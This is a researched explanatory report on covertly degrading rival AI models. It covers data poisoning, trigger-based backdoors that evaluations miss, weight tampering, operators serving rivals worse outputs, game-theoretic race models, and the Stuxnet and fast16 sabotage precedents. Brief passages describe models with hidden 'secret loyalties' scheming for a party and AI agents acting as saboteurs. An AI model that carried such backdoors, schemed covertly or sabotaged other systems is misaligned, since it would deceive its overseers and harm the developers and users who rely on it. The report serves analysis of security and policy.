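# Covert sabotage of rival AI systems in the competition between states and between developers

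## What it means to degrade a rival's AI covertly

Covertly degrading a rival's AI means making it less capable or less reliable in such a way that the rival either does not notice or cannot tell who did it. States and companies could each be the attacker or the target. The subject lies between computer security (how intruders corrupt systems) and the study of international rivalry (why they would want to). Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because governments increasingly treat them as a source of military and economic power. There is no public evidence that a state has covertly degraded a rival's frontier model. The public record contains earlier sabotage of other technologies, laboratory demonstrations, proposals, some practices of commercial developers, and many accusations.

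### How developers make a frontier model, and where an attacker could corrupt it

The developer of a frontier model starts by gathering text, computer code and images, much of it from the public web, and filtering out duplicates and junk. Since anyone can publish on the web, a hostile party can attack at this stage without access to the company. *Data poisoning* means placing material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. For example, if somebody fills public code repositories with thousands of examples that use a popular encryption library wrongly, a model that trains on them may later write the same mistake into its users' programs. But an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives the filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy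 (IAPS), an American think tank.

The developer also needs many thousands of specialised chips that work together in data centres for weeks or months. In principle, a hostile supplier or an intruder could alter the chips, or the software that divides the work among them, so that calculations are slightly wrong or take too long. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyse bugs in the training infrastructure but consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

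Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers call this error the loss and watch it fall. In post-training, smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and ratings teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. But an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data.

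Poison in either phase can implant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a shorter essay on the same theme, Banerjee gives the example of a model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47" and otherwise behaves normally. An obscure trigger like this is hard to find but does limited harm, since it affects only the code that contains it. A broad trigger, such as any sign that the code is American, would affect far more victims, but Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that somebody would discover it in testing before release.

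Training produces a file of numbers called *weights*, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how the model behaves. Someone with access to the file could set some of the numbers to zero, add random noise, or swap the whole file for the weights of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. A swap bypasses every precaution the developer took with its data. The usual defence is a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the contents.

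The developer then tests the system with benchmarks (standard sets of problems with known answers) and safety checks. An intruder could falsify the results or design the damage so that the tests miss it. Tests miss a backdoor, for example, when they never include its trigger.

The last stage is deployment, when the company serves the model to customers from its own computers or publishes the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model). If the developer trains on user feedback, an organised group of users can do some harm by coaxing bad answers out of the model and rating them highly. The operator can do more harm, since it decides what each customer receives and can give some of them worse answers without changing the weights.

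That power matters because of *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. A small company might put a million questions to a leading chatbot and train its own model to imitate the answers. It then depends on a source of data that a competitor controls. In an experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Competing companies normally start from different ones, so the effect gives a developer little direct leverage over a foreign copier, though feeding the copier plainly wrong answers would not require it.

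### Sabotage, subversion and the other ways to hurt a competitor

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. In *model sabotage*, the attacker lowers the model's general performance by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less reliable or more expensive to run. In *model subversion*, the attacker makes the model serve the attacker's ends. They worry least about a systematic political bias, since evaluators can find one by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Backdoors concern them more, because they are already feasible and can lie dormant through an evaluation. They consider a "secret loyalty" the gravest case. A model with one would scheme on someone's behalf in many kinds of situations without any trigger, though they judged that models at the time of writing lacked the ability.

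Covert degradation is mostly sabotage in this sense, but it can overlap with subversion. One of their examples is a military drone that performs normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. This counts as subversion because the drone follows a hidden instruction, but it also leaves the owner with an unreliable drone.

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker: states, which they think are the most likely, then insiders, AI agents with their own goals, and terrorist organisations. They do not list competing companies, although a developer that sells its model to rivals could give them bad answers without breaking into their systems. They thought sabotage by states was unlikely at the level AI had reached when they wrote, but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

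The report also classifies these attacks using a standard information security scheme, which divides what a defender must protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Property | Meaning for an AI system | Example of an attack | Present state, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Weights, training data and methods stay secret | Stealing the weights | Partly addressed, notably by a study from the research organisation RAND |
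| Integrity | Nobody has secretly altered the model, its data or the infrastructure | Planting a backdoor | Too little attention |
| Availability | The system runs when people need it | Knocking a data centre offline with a flood of traffic | Well addressed, since outages cost companies money |

Covert degradation is an attack on the integrity of a rival's AI system, and it works only as long as the victim keeps trusting that system. Theft breaches confidentiality. A spy who copies a competitor's weights gains a model, but the competitor's own copy still works as before. An open attack, whether by missile or by a flood of traffic, destroys availability, and the victim knows at once that something has happened even if it cannot prove who was responsible.

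Open denial falls outside the scheme, because it keeps from a rival something the rival does not yet have. Export controls on chips are the main example, and a company's refusal to sell access to its model is another. The effects can resemble those of sabotage. According to the late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has allegedly postponed releases for lack of advanced chips, while Washington has tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese firms. But Zhipu knows what it is missing and why, and can look for other chips or rewrite its software to need fewer. Closing a competitor's account is also open denial, whereas leaving it open and secretly returning worse answers is covert degradation.

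### Why a damaged model looks like a disappointing one

Large training runs can go wrong for many innocent reasons, including a poor mixture of data, a faulty chip, weights adjusted too fast or too slowly, and a design that worked at small scale but fails at large scale. Sabotage could look like any of these. In ordinary software, an investigator can at least read the code that somebody changed, but a model's behaviour comes from patterns spread across its weights, and no inspector can identify which weights a poisoned page altered. The developer usually has no undamaged version for comparison either, because a second full-scale run would cost as much as the first.

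Crude tampering is easier to spot. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training and record the loss for each. Inspection reveals weights set to zero, and random noise makes the loss jump away from its expected curve. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage in general is relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance and running benchmarks. Banerjee is more doubtful in his essay, where he notes that some attacks could hurt a model's real work without hurting its benchmark scores, and that a developer that does see its scores fall may still struggle to find the source of the damage. He also suspects that companies in a hurry skip checks they could make.

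How easily a developer can detect sabotage depends largely on when it occurs. If an intruder alters finished weights, the developer can compare the model with measurements taken before the change. But when the training data was poisoned from the start, the recorded loss curve already reflects the poison, and the developer can compare it only with a forecast of what the run should have achieved. A large shortfall would prompt an inquiry, while a small one would look like the result of a slightly optimistic forecast.

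Finding the cause would still leave the question of attribution, or who carried out the operation. A foreign agent or a tired contractor could have put a batch of wrong answers in a training set. A company may also suspect a rival of causing a failure that was accidental.

### The competitors and the gap between them

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. Most of these Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. According to the same source, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, and China's six leading AI companies together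 earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The US and Chinese governments want somewhat different things from AI. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and limits the chips that China can buy. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack.

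How far China trails depends on the measure. The most recent reading, from late November 2026, uses the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and points do not convert neatly into time. 80,000 Hours reported in late 2026 that the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found from 2023 to the end of 2025 on its Capabilities Index, another composite of benchmarks. The lag ranged from four to 14 months over that period.

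Tom's Hardware also projects that the lag may grow to nine months as chips and distillation become harder to obtain. It supports its case with a gap of six to seven months that Epoch measured, but that figure is narrower than the article makes it appear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open-weight models with closed ones only on cybersecurity.

Some measurements make the gap look far smaller. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence puts it at 3 per cent in early October on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But a two-point difference between scores above 80 may hide how hard the remaining problems are, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)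 has reported a larger gap. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an American model eight months older and said the gap was widening. The Decoder pointed to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI later found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The fairest single estimate for late 2026 seems to be about half a year, give or take a month or two.

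Nobody has settled how far ahead of China the United States needs to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recounts asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. The lead is also small relative to the precision of public capability scores. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight points on its Capabilities Index, or four months. Its confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, runs from about 141 to 147. Damage that set a developer back a month or two could therefore fall within the margin of error, and outsiders would have no way to detect it from the published scores.

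## Why a competitor might sabotage a rival instead of working faster

A state or company that trails the leader by about half a year can try to speed up its own work or slow the leader down. Speeding up takes more chips, electricity and researchers, all of which are scarce. Sabotage may need only a few skilled intruders or one well-placed employee, although the victim may retaliate if it finds out.

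### The motives

Writers on international rivalry worry most about states that fear a rival will gain a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. For a state that believes this, coming second threatens its survival. The case for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct but reject, implies that a state should prioritise avoiding anything that slows its own frontier development and trying to slow its competitors'. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The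 phrase could refer equally to export controls or sabotage.

A competitor may also sabotage a rival to gain time. Delaying the rival by a few months could let a competitor that is behind finish its own model or build a data centre, or let one that is ahead test a system properly without losing its lead.

Armed forces have a reason to sabotage a rival's AI regardless of who has the best model. They gain if the enemy's targeting or planning software fails during a war, so they would want the damage to stay hidden until the fighting starts. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, and that both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

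Companies can have purely commercial motives for sabotage. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed some salesmen only to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. This left the market open for Patterson later. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic research, describes the case (Chowdhury and Gürtler 2015). An AI developer would benefit in the same way if customers began to see a competitor's model as unreliable.

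Finally, a competitor may fear that its rival will build something unsafe. If an uncontrolled system could harm everyone, even a state with no hope of building one itself benefits from a delay. But secret tampering is a poor way to reduce this danger, since a model with corrupted data or altered weights may behave less predictably than the one its developer meant to build.

### What economists know about sabotage in contests

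In economics, a contest is a situation in which people or organisations spend resources to win a prize and cannot get those resources back if they lose. Patent races, promotions and wars are examples. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) studies firms that reward workers by comparing them with their colleagues. A worker in such a firm can get ahead by doing better or by sabotage, which Lazear defined as any costly action by which one worker harms another's output. He argued that narrower pay differences make sabotage less tempting.

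Chowdhury and Gürtler express the choice as a formula. A contestant's expected payoff is

π = w₂ + p × Δw − c

where w₂ is what a loser receives, p is the chance of winning, Δw is the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize, and c is the cost of everything the contestant does. Effort and sabotage both raise p, and both add to c. The cost of sabotage includes carrying it out, hiding it and facing punishment if somebody discovers it. A contestant who calculates correctly will keep adding sabotage until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in.

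The evidence that Chowdhury and Gürtler review mostly supports the theory. Spanish football teams committed more fouls after the league increased the number of points for a win. Judo fighters committed more illegal defensive acts after a 2009 rule change let them commit one without a penalty. Saboteurs usually target the most able contestant, who is the main obstacle to their winning. Contestants who expect sabotage make less effort, and in contests with several rounds they may hold back early to avoid becoming the target. If AI developers behaved similarly, attackers would concentrate on the leader, and the leader would have a reason to hide how far ahead it was.

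However, nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory games and sport, because saboteurs elsewhere rarely leave records. Laboratory players who suffer sabotage tend to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters others, but only if the victim knows whom to blame. Retaliation may therefore deter covert operations less than it deters fouls committed in front of a referee.

### A worked example

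A simple contest with invented numbers shows when sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose two competitors want a prize that only one of them can win, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the leader's effort is 60 and the follower's is 40, the follower has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose the follower secretly corrupts some of the leader's training data, wasting a quarter of the leader's effort. The leader still puts in 60 but achieves only what 45 would have. The follower's chance rises to 40/(40 + 45), or 47.1 per cent. To reach the same figure by its own work, the follower would have to raise its effort by a third, from 40 to 53.3.

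| Situation | Leader's effective effort | Follower's effective effort | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| The follower cuts the leader's effort by 25% | 45 | 40 | 47.1% |
| The follower works a third harder instead | 60 | 53.3 | 47.1% |
| The leader cuts the follower's effort by 25% | 60 | 30 | 33.3% |
| Each cuts the other's effort by 25% | 45 | 30 | 40% |

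Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on the risk of exposure. If the prize is worth 100 and the operation costs 1, the extra 7.1 percentage points yield a net gain of about 6.1 before any penalty. If exposure brings a penalty of 30 and has probability q, the expected penalty is 30q, so sabotage is worthwhile only if q is below about 20 per cent. This assumes that the damage lasts even after exposure. If the leader could then repair everything in time, the limit would fall to about 16 per cent.

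The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. With the same cost and penalty, a prize of more than about 440 would make sabotage worthwhile even if exposure were certain. This is why belief in a decisive lead matters so much. A state that thinks its survival is at stake sees the prize as enormous, and a penalty that would deter a company, such as a fine or the loss of some customers, would hardly affect its decision.

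The leader has almost the same incentive as the follower, since cutting the follower's effort by 25 per cent would raise the leader's chance from 60 to 66.7 per cent. If both sides do this, the odds return to 60:40, but both have paid for an operation and risked a penalty. If progress is proportional to effective effort, both also need a third more time to finish the same work. Yet a side that stopped alone would lose about seven percentage points. As long as exposure is unlikely, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

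A third competitor weakens the incentive to sabotage. If one joins with an effort of 20, the total rises to 120 and the follower starts with a 33.3 per cent chance of winning. When the follower cuts the leader's effort from 60 to 45, the leader's chance falls by 7.1 percentage points. The follower gains 4.8 of those points, and the third competitor gains the other 2.4, a third of the total, without acting or taking any risk. Sabotage now benefits the follower only if the chance of exposure is below about 12.5 per cent. The follower could also get the same gain by raising its own effort by 23 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when there were only two competitors.

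Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because a saboteur shares the gain with every other rival of its victim. By this reasoning, two states that regard each other as their only serious competitor have more reason to sabotage each other than any one of a dozen competing companies has to sabotage a rival. The argument does not apply when a single operation harms all the rivals at once. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment with that feature, in which the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage. Poisoned material on the public web might harm all rivals in this way, if the attacker could keep it out of its own training data.

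### Whether sabotage makes developers more careless

The example treats effort as the only choice, but developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

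A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the team in second place. The team in second place can win only if it takes fewer precautions than the leader by at least Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The leader is secure when these are equal, and solving for s gives

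s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. A narrower lead or greater enmity therefore means less care.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, as does knowledge of capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but later models share the basic mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as familiar that competitors underinvest in safety, and cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed.

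The paper by Armstrong and colleagues does not deal with sabotage, but it is easy to add to their model. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a follower openly damages the leader's project and halves the lead to 0.3, the leader drops its safety to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Secrecy does not lower this risk. A leader that does not know about the damage keeps its safety at 0.6, but the saboteur, which does know, can win by setting its own safety just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is again about 70 per cent, though the saboteur now wins instead of the leader.

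If the leader sabotages the follower, the danger falls, because a wider lead gives the leader more room to take precautions. If both sides damage each other equally, the lead and the danger stay the same. That last result reflects a limitation of the model, in which precautions do not improve with time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk grows or stays level as the gap widens. Suppose that g is 0.5 and both firms are developing at full speed. The gap then widens at a speed of 0.5. If sabotage cuts only the leader's speed to 0.75, the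 gap widens at 0.25 until the follower overtakes at full speed, and then at 0.5 again. If each firm holds the other to 0.75 through sabotage, the gap continues to widen at 0.25.

Mutual sabotage could make a race safer by slowing AI development while safety research continues. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which AI progress stays slow because states sabotage one another's projects or threaten to. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use such threats to deter AI projects. For this to work, security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it.

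How firms respond to sabotage is uncertain, even in theory. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler mostly report that the expectation of sabotage discourages effort. Konrad found that it may increase total effort in lobbying contests. In Kräkel's model, which the survey also covers, players choose whether to help or harm each other before they choose their effort, and one may help its opponent to avoid a close contest that would take a lot of effort.

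Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of human players choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

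These findings are tentative. The researchers had preregistered different hypotheses, chiefly that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and the data did not support them. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move. The risk also fell only on the careless player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the results fit one conclusion by Armstrong and colleagues, that a leader who loses ground is likely to become less careful. A follower that secretly damages the leader should probably expect a closer and more reckless race. The race would probably slow only if the damage were large or the leader sabotaged the follower in return.

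### Why a race may invite preventive attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether the United States should start a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that the decision to race would itself provoke interference. They accept two assumptions made by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive and understand what is at stake.

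If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, especially if superintelligence could disable their nuclear deterrents. A state that cannot keep pace might try to disrupt the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons. They add that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker may think these options are less likely to provoke full retaliation. This argument applies at least as strongly to covert degradation, which would seem even safer to an attacker.

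Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the research has a stronger reason to attack, while one that can steal it keeps pace and defeats the project's purpose. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a project to avoid a serious risk of conflict: its adversaries do not understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States misleads them about its progress, or the adversaries believe they can win. They think the first contradicts the reason for racing and the second is unlikely, given the visible scale of the work. The third requires a race too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety.

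They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. Racing is then a state's best choice only if it expects the other to race. Advocates of racing assume different payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give as 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer against 0 for its rival. With those numbers, it is always better to race. The two sides therefore disagree about how bad it would be to win the race, and a government that sees little risk of war or of losing control of its own AI will not be convinced that it faces a trust dilemma.

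Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack preventively. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But they consider an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Their doubts apply more to missile strikes than to covert sabotage, which a government could order without deciding to risk a war.

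### What the models leave out

In the worked example and in the version of the race where capabilities are public, everybody knows who is ahead and by how much. In reality, AI strength is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of it are often wrong. A government might attack a rival that was never going to overtake it, or damage a project that was already failing and then credit the operation with the failure. Fudenberg and Koh add that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can conceal new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal understanding to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safer, but in their model each team makes one choice and cannot respond to the others, so there is no understanding to break.

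The penalty of 30 is also too simple. A victim could respond in ways other than sabotage, such as restricting trade, expelling diplomats, attacking power networks or supporting the saboteur's enemies. These responses could harm people who had no part in the decision, and the agency that plans the operation may not take that harm into account. In some experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players could retaliate against retaliation, and the damage escalated until everyone had lost.

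The models also treat the competitors as separate, although they share suppliers. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and developers in both countries use much of the same public web data and open-source software. An attack on a common supplier that cut each side's effort by 25 per cent would leave the odds in the worked example at 60:40, so the attacker would have used resources to slow itself down without improving its chances. Distillation also links the competitors, because a follower that learns from the leader's model picks up its faults. If a quarter of the follower's effective effort came from copying the leader, and lost value at the same rate as the leader's own work, a 25 per cent cut to the leader's effort would raise the follower's chance to 45.5 per cent instead of 47.1.

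## Stuxnet and fast16: earlier covert sabotage of a rival's technical work

The economic models assume that secret sabotage slows the victim down. The best public evidence on whether it does comes from Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked the programme with Stuxnet, a computer virus that broke machines. Somebody probably also attacked it with fast16, malicious software that security researchers explained only in 2026. Because fast16 falsified calculations, it is the closest known precedent for corrupting an AI training run.

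### How fast16 altered simulations

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, published the first public account of the fast16 malware in April 2026. *fast16* (2026) describes malware whose parts carry build dates between June and August 2005. One part was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, which spread over local Windows networks through weak administrator passwords. The worm could also install a driver that ran deep inside the operating system and inspected programs as Windows read them from the disk. The driver compared their instructions with 101 stored patterns and, where it found a match, changed the instructions before they ran.

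Most of the changes only redirected the program from one step to another. One change was a block of arithmetic that scaled the numbers in three of the program's internal tables. To find out which software the attackers were targeting, SentinelLABS searched a large collection of programs from the period for the same patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering package; and MOHID, which models water.

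Within days, the security blog Reversemode had analysed the code's arithmetic. Its *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) shows that the code let a simulation run normally until it reached a certain stage, then left low values alone, reduced middling ones linearly and replaced high ones with a fixed number. Reversemode could not tell what the code's constants (19, 48 and 60) represented, but guessed that the target was a simulation of how materials bend and break.

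In May, *Fast16*, by another security company, Symantec, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN. Symantec found that the malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when an explosion compresses it, so Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear weapons. Reversemode's constants fit this conclusion. Uranium's ordinary density is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and Symantec found that the reductions reached their full size at densities including 48 and 60.

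The malware lowered the pressure values that the program reported. In the routine for LS-DYNA, the reduction grew steadily with density, and at 60 grams per cubic centimetre the program would have reported only 1 per cent of the true pressure. In a simulation that reached 33 grams per cubic centimetre, as one of Symantec's tests did, the reported pressure would therefore be about 10 per cent too low.

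### What the engineers would have seen

Researchers disagree about how the false figures would have affected the engineers who read them. In journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zetter Zero Day, David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, says the engineers would have concluded that their design had failed to compress the uranium enough for a chain reaction. They might then have added explosives or reworked their mathematics to fix a problem that did not exist. He expects that this wasted time and money and hurt morale. SentinelLABS had mentioned catastrophic damage as a possibility, but Albright doubts that any false result led to a real accident.

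Symantec is less sure of the direction of the error. In its test, the altered pressures made the simulated material compress further than it should have, which is hard to reconcile with engineers concluding that the compression was too weak. Symantec leaves open whether the malware made a bad design look good, made a good one look bad, or just made the results look strange. An expert might have noticed a problem, because the malware changed one output but not related quantities.

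Some of the damage was probably conspicuous, even if nobody guessed the cause. Albright thinks that engineers would not have found a drop of 1 to 5 per cent unusual, but under the LS-DYNA rule the reduction exceeds 5 per cent above a density of about 31.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Another routine cut its outputs to a tenth of their normal value.

The engineers using the two programs may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec found separate sets of patterns for up to ten builds of the programs, and the attackers seem to have added a set for an older build after one for a newer build. The engineers may have blamed the software and gone back to a version they trusted, and the attackers may then have added patterns for that version. If so, somebody was telling the attackers which version the engineers were using.

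An engineer who doubts a result will often repeat the calculation on another computer. If a faulty chip caused the error, the second computer would give a different answer. Fast16 had spread to the second computer too, so the answers matched, which is normally a sign that the result is right. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a separate system would have exposed the tampering, but computers on the same network with the same protections were likely to carry the same infection. A physical experiment would also have exposed it, but Albright believes that by 2005 Iran's weapons research had shrunk to computer simulation, which would have left the engineers with no experimental results for comparison.

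The attackers also tried to keep outsiders from finding the worm. It copied itself only to addresses inside the local network, and it did not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products.

### The evidence for an American origin and an Iranian target

The main evidence of fast16's origin comes from a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, so that they could avoid interfering with friendly operations. The note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew of the malware and did not consider it hostile, which points to the United States or an ally. However, the leak did not include fast16 itself, and the note does not identify the malware's author.

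SentinelLABS calls the malware state-level work but does not name a country. It says the code contains version labels in a 1970s and 1980s style typical of programmers trained on older government and military systems, but such programmers worked in many countries. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware "probably US in origin". Zetter names the United States, Israel or another ally, and the published evidence does not support anything more specific.

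The evidence that Iran was the target is also circumstantial. SentinelLABS cites public reports that Iranians used LS-DYNA in research related to nuclear weapons. One of these, a review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), argues that Iran has probably violated the 2015 nuclear agreement's ban on modelling nuclear explosive devices. But the review relies on recent scientific papers, which are not evidence of what software Iranian engineers used in 2005. Albright says other academic publications indicate that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were in Iran at the time. He also cites the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, but Albright told her he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

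Intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran still had much of a weapons programme to sabotage. American agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. No victim of fast16 has come forward. Researchers have a single sample, which an unknown person uploaded to a public malware database in October 2017, and they cannot say when the attackers released it or how long it delayed anyone's work.

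### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Much more is known about Stuxnet. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where Iran used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Zetter told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the US and Israel built the virus, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

According to Zetter, the attackers registered the internet addresses for controlling Stuxnet in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States early in 2006. President George W. Bush saw the results and approved the operation, and a Dutch mole installed the virus at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. The virus raised the pressure inside centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attackers wanted to slow enrichment while diplomats brought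 Iran back to negotiations, so they aimed for breakages over a long period that engineers could not explain, rather than the immediate destruction of the plant.

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, began as an inference. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often break, but these losses were larger than expected and came during a long spell of poor performance. Ali Akbar Salehi, who had run Iran's atomic energy organisation, confirmed an attack but not the number of centrifuges lost. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes him as saying that "Westerners sent a virus" to the country's nuclear sites.

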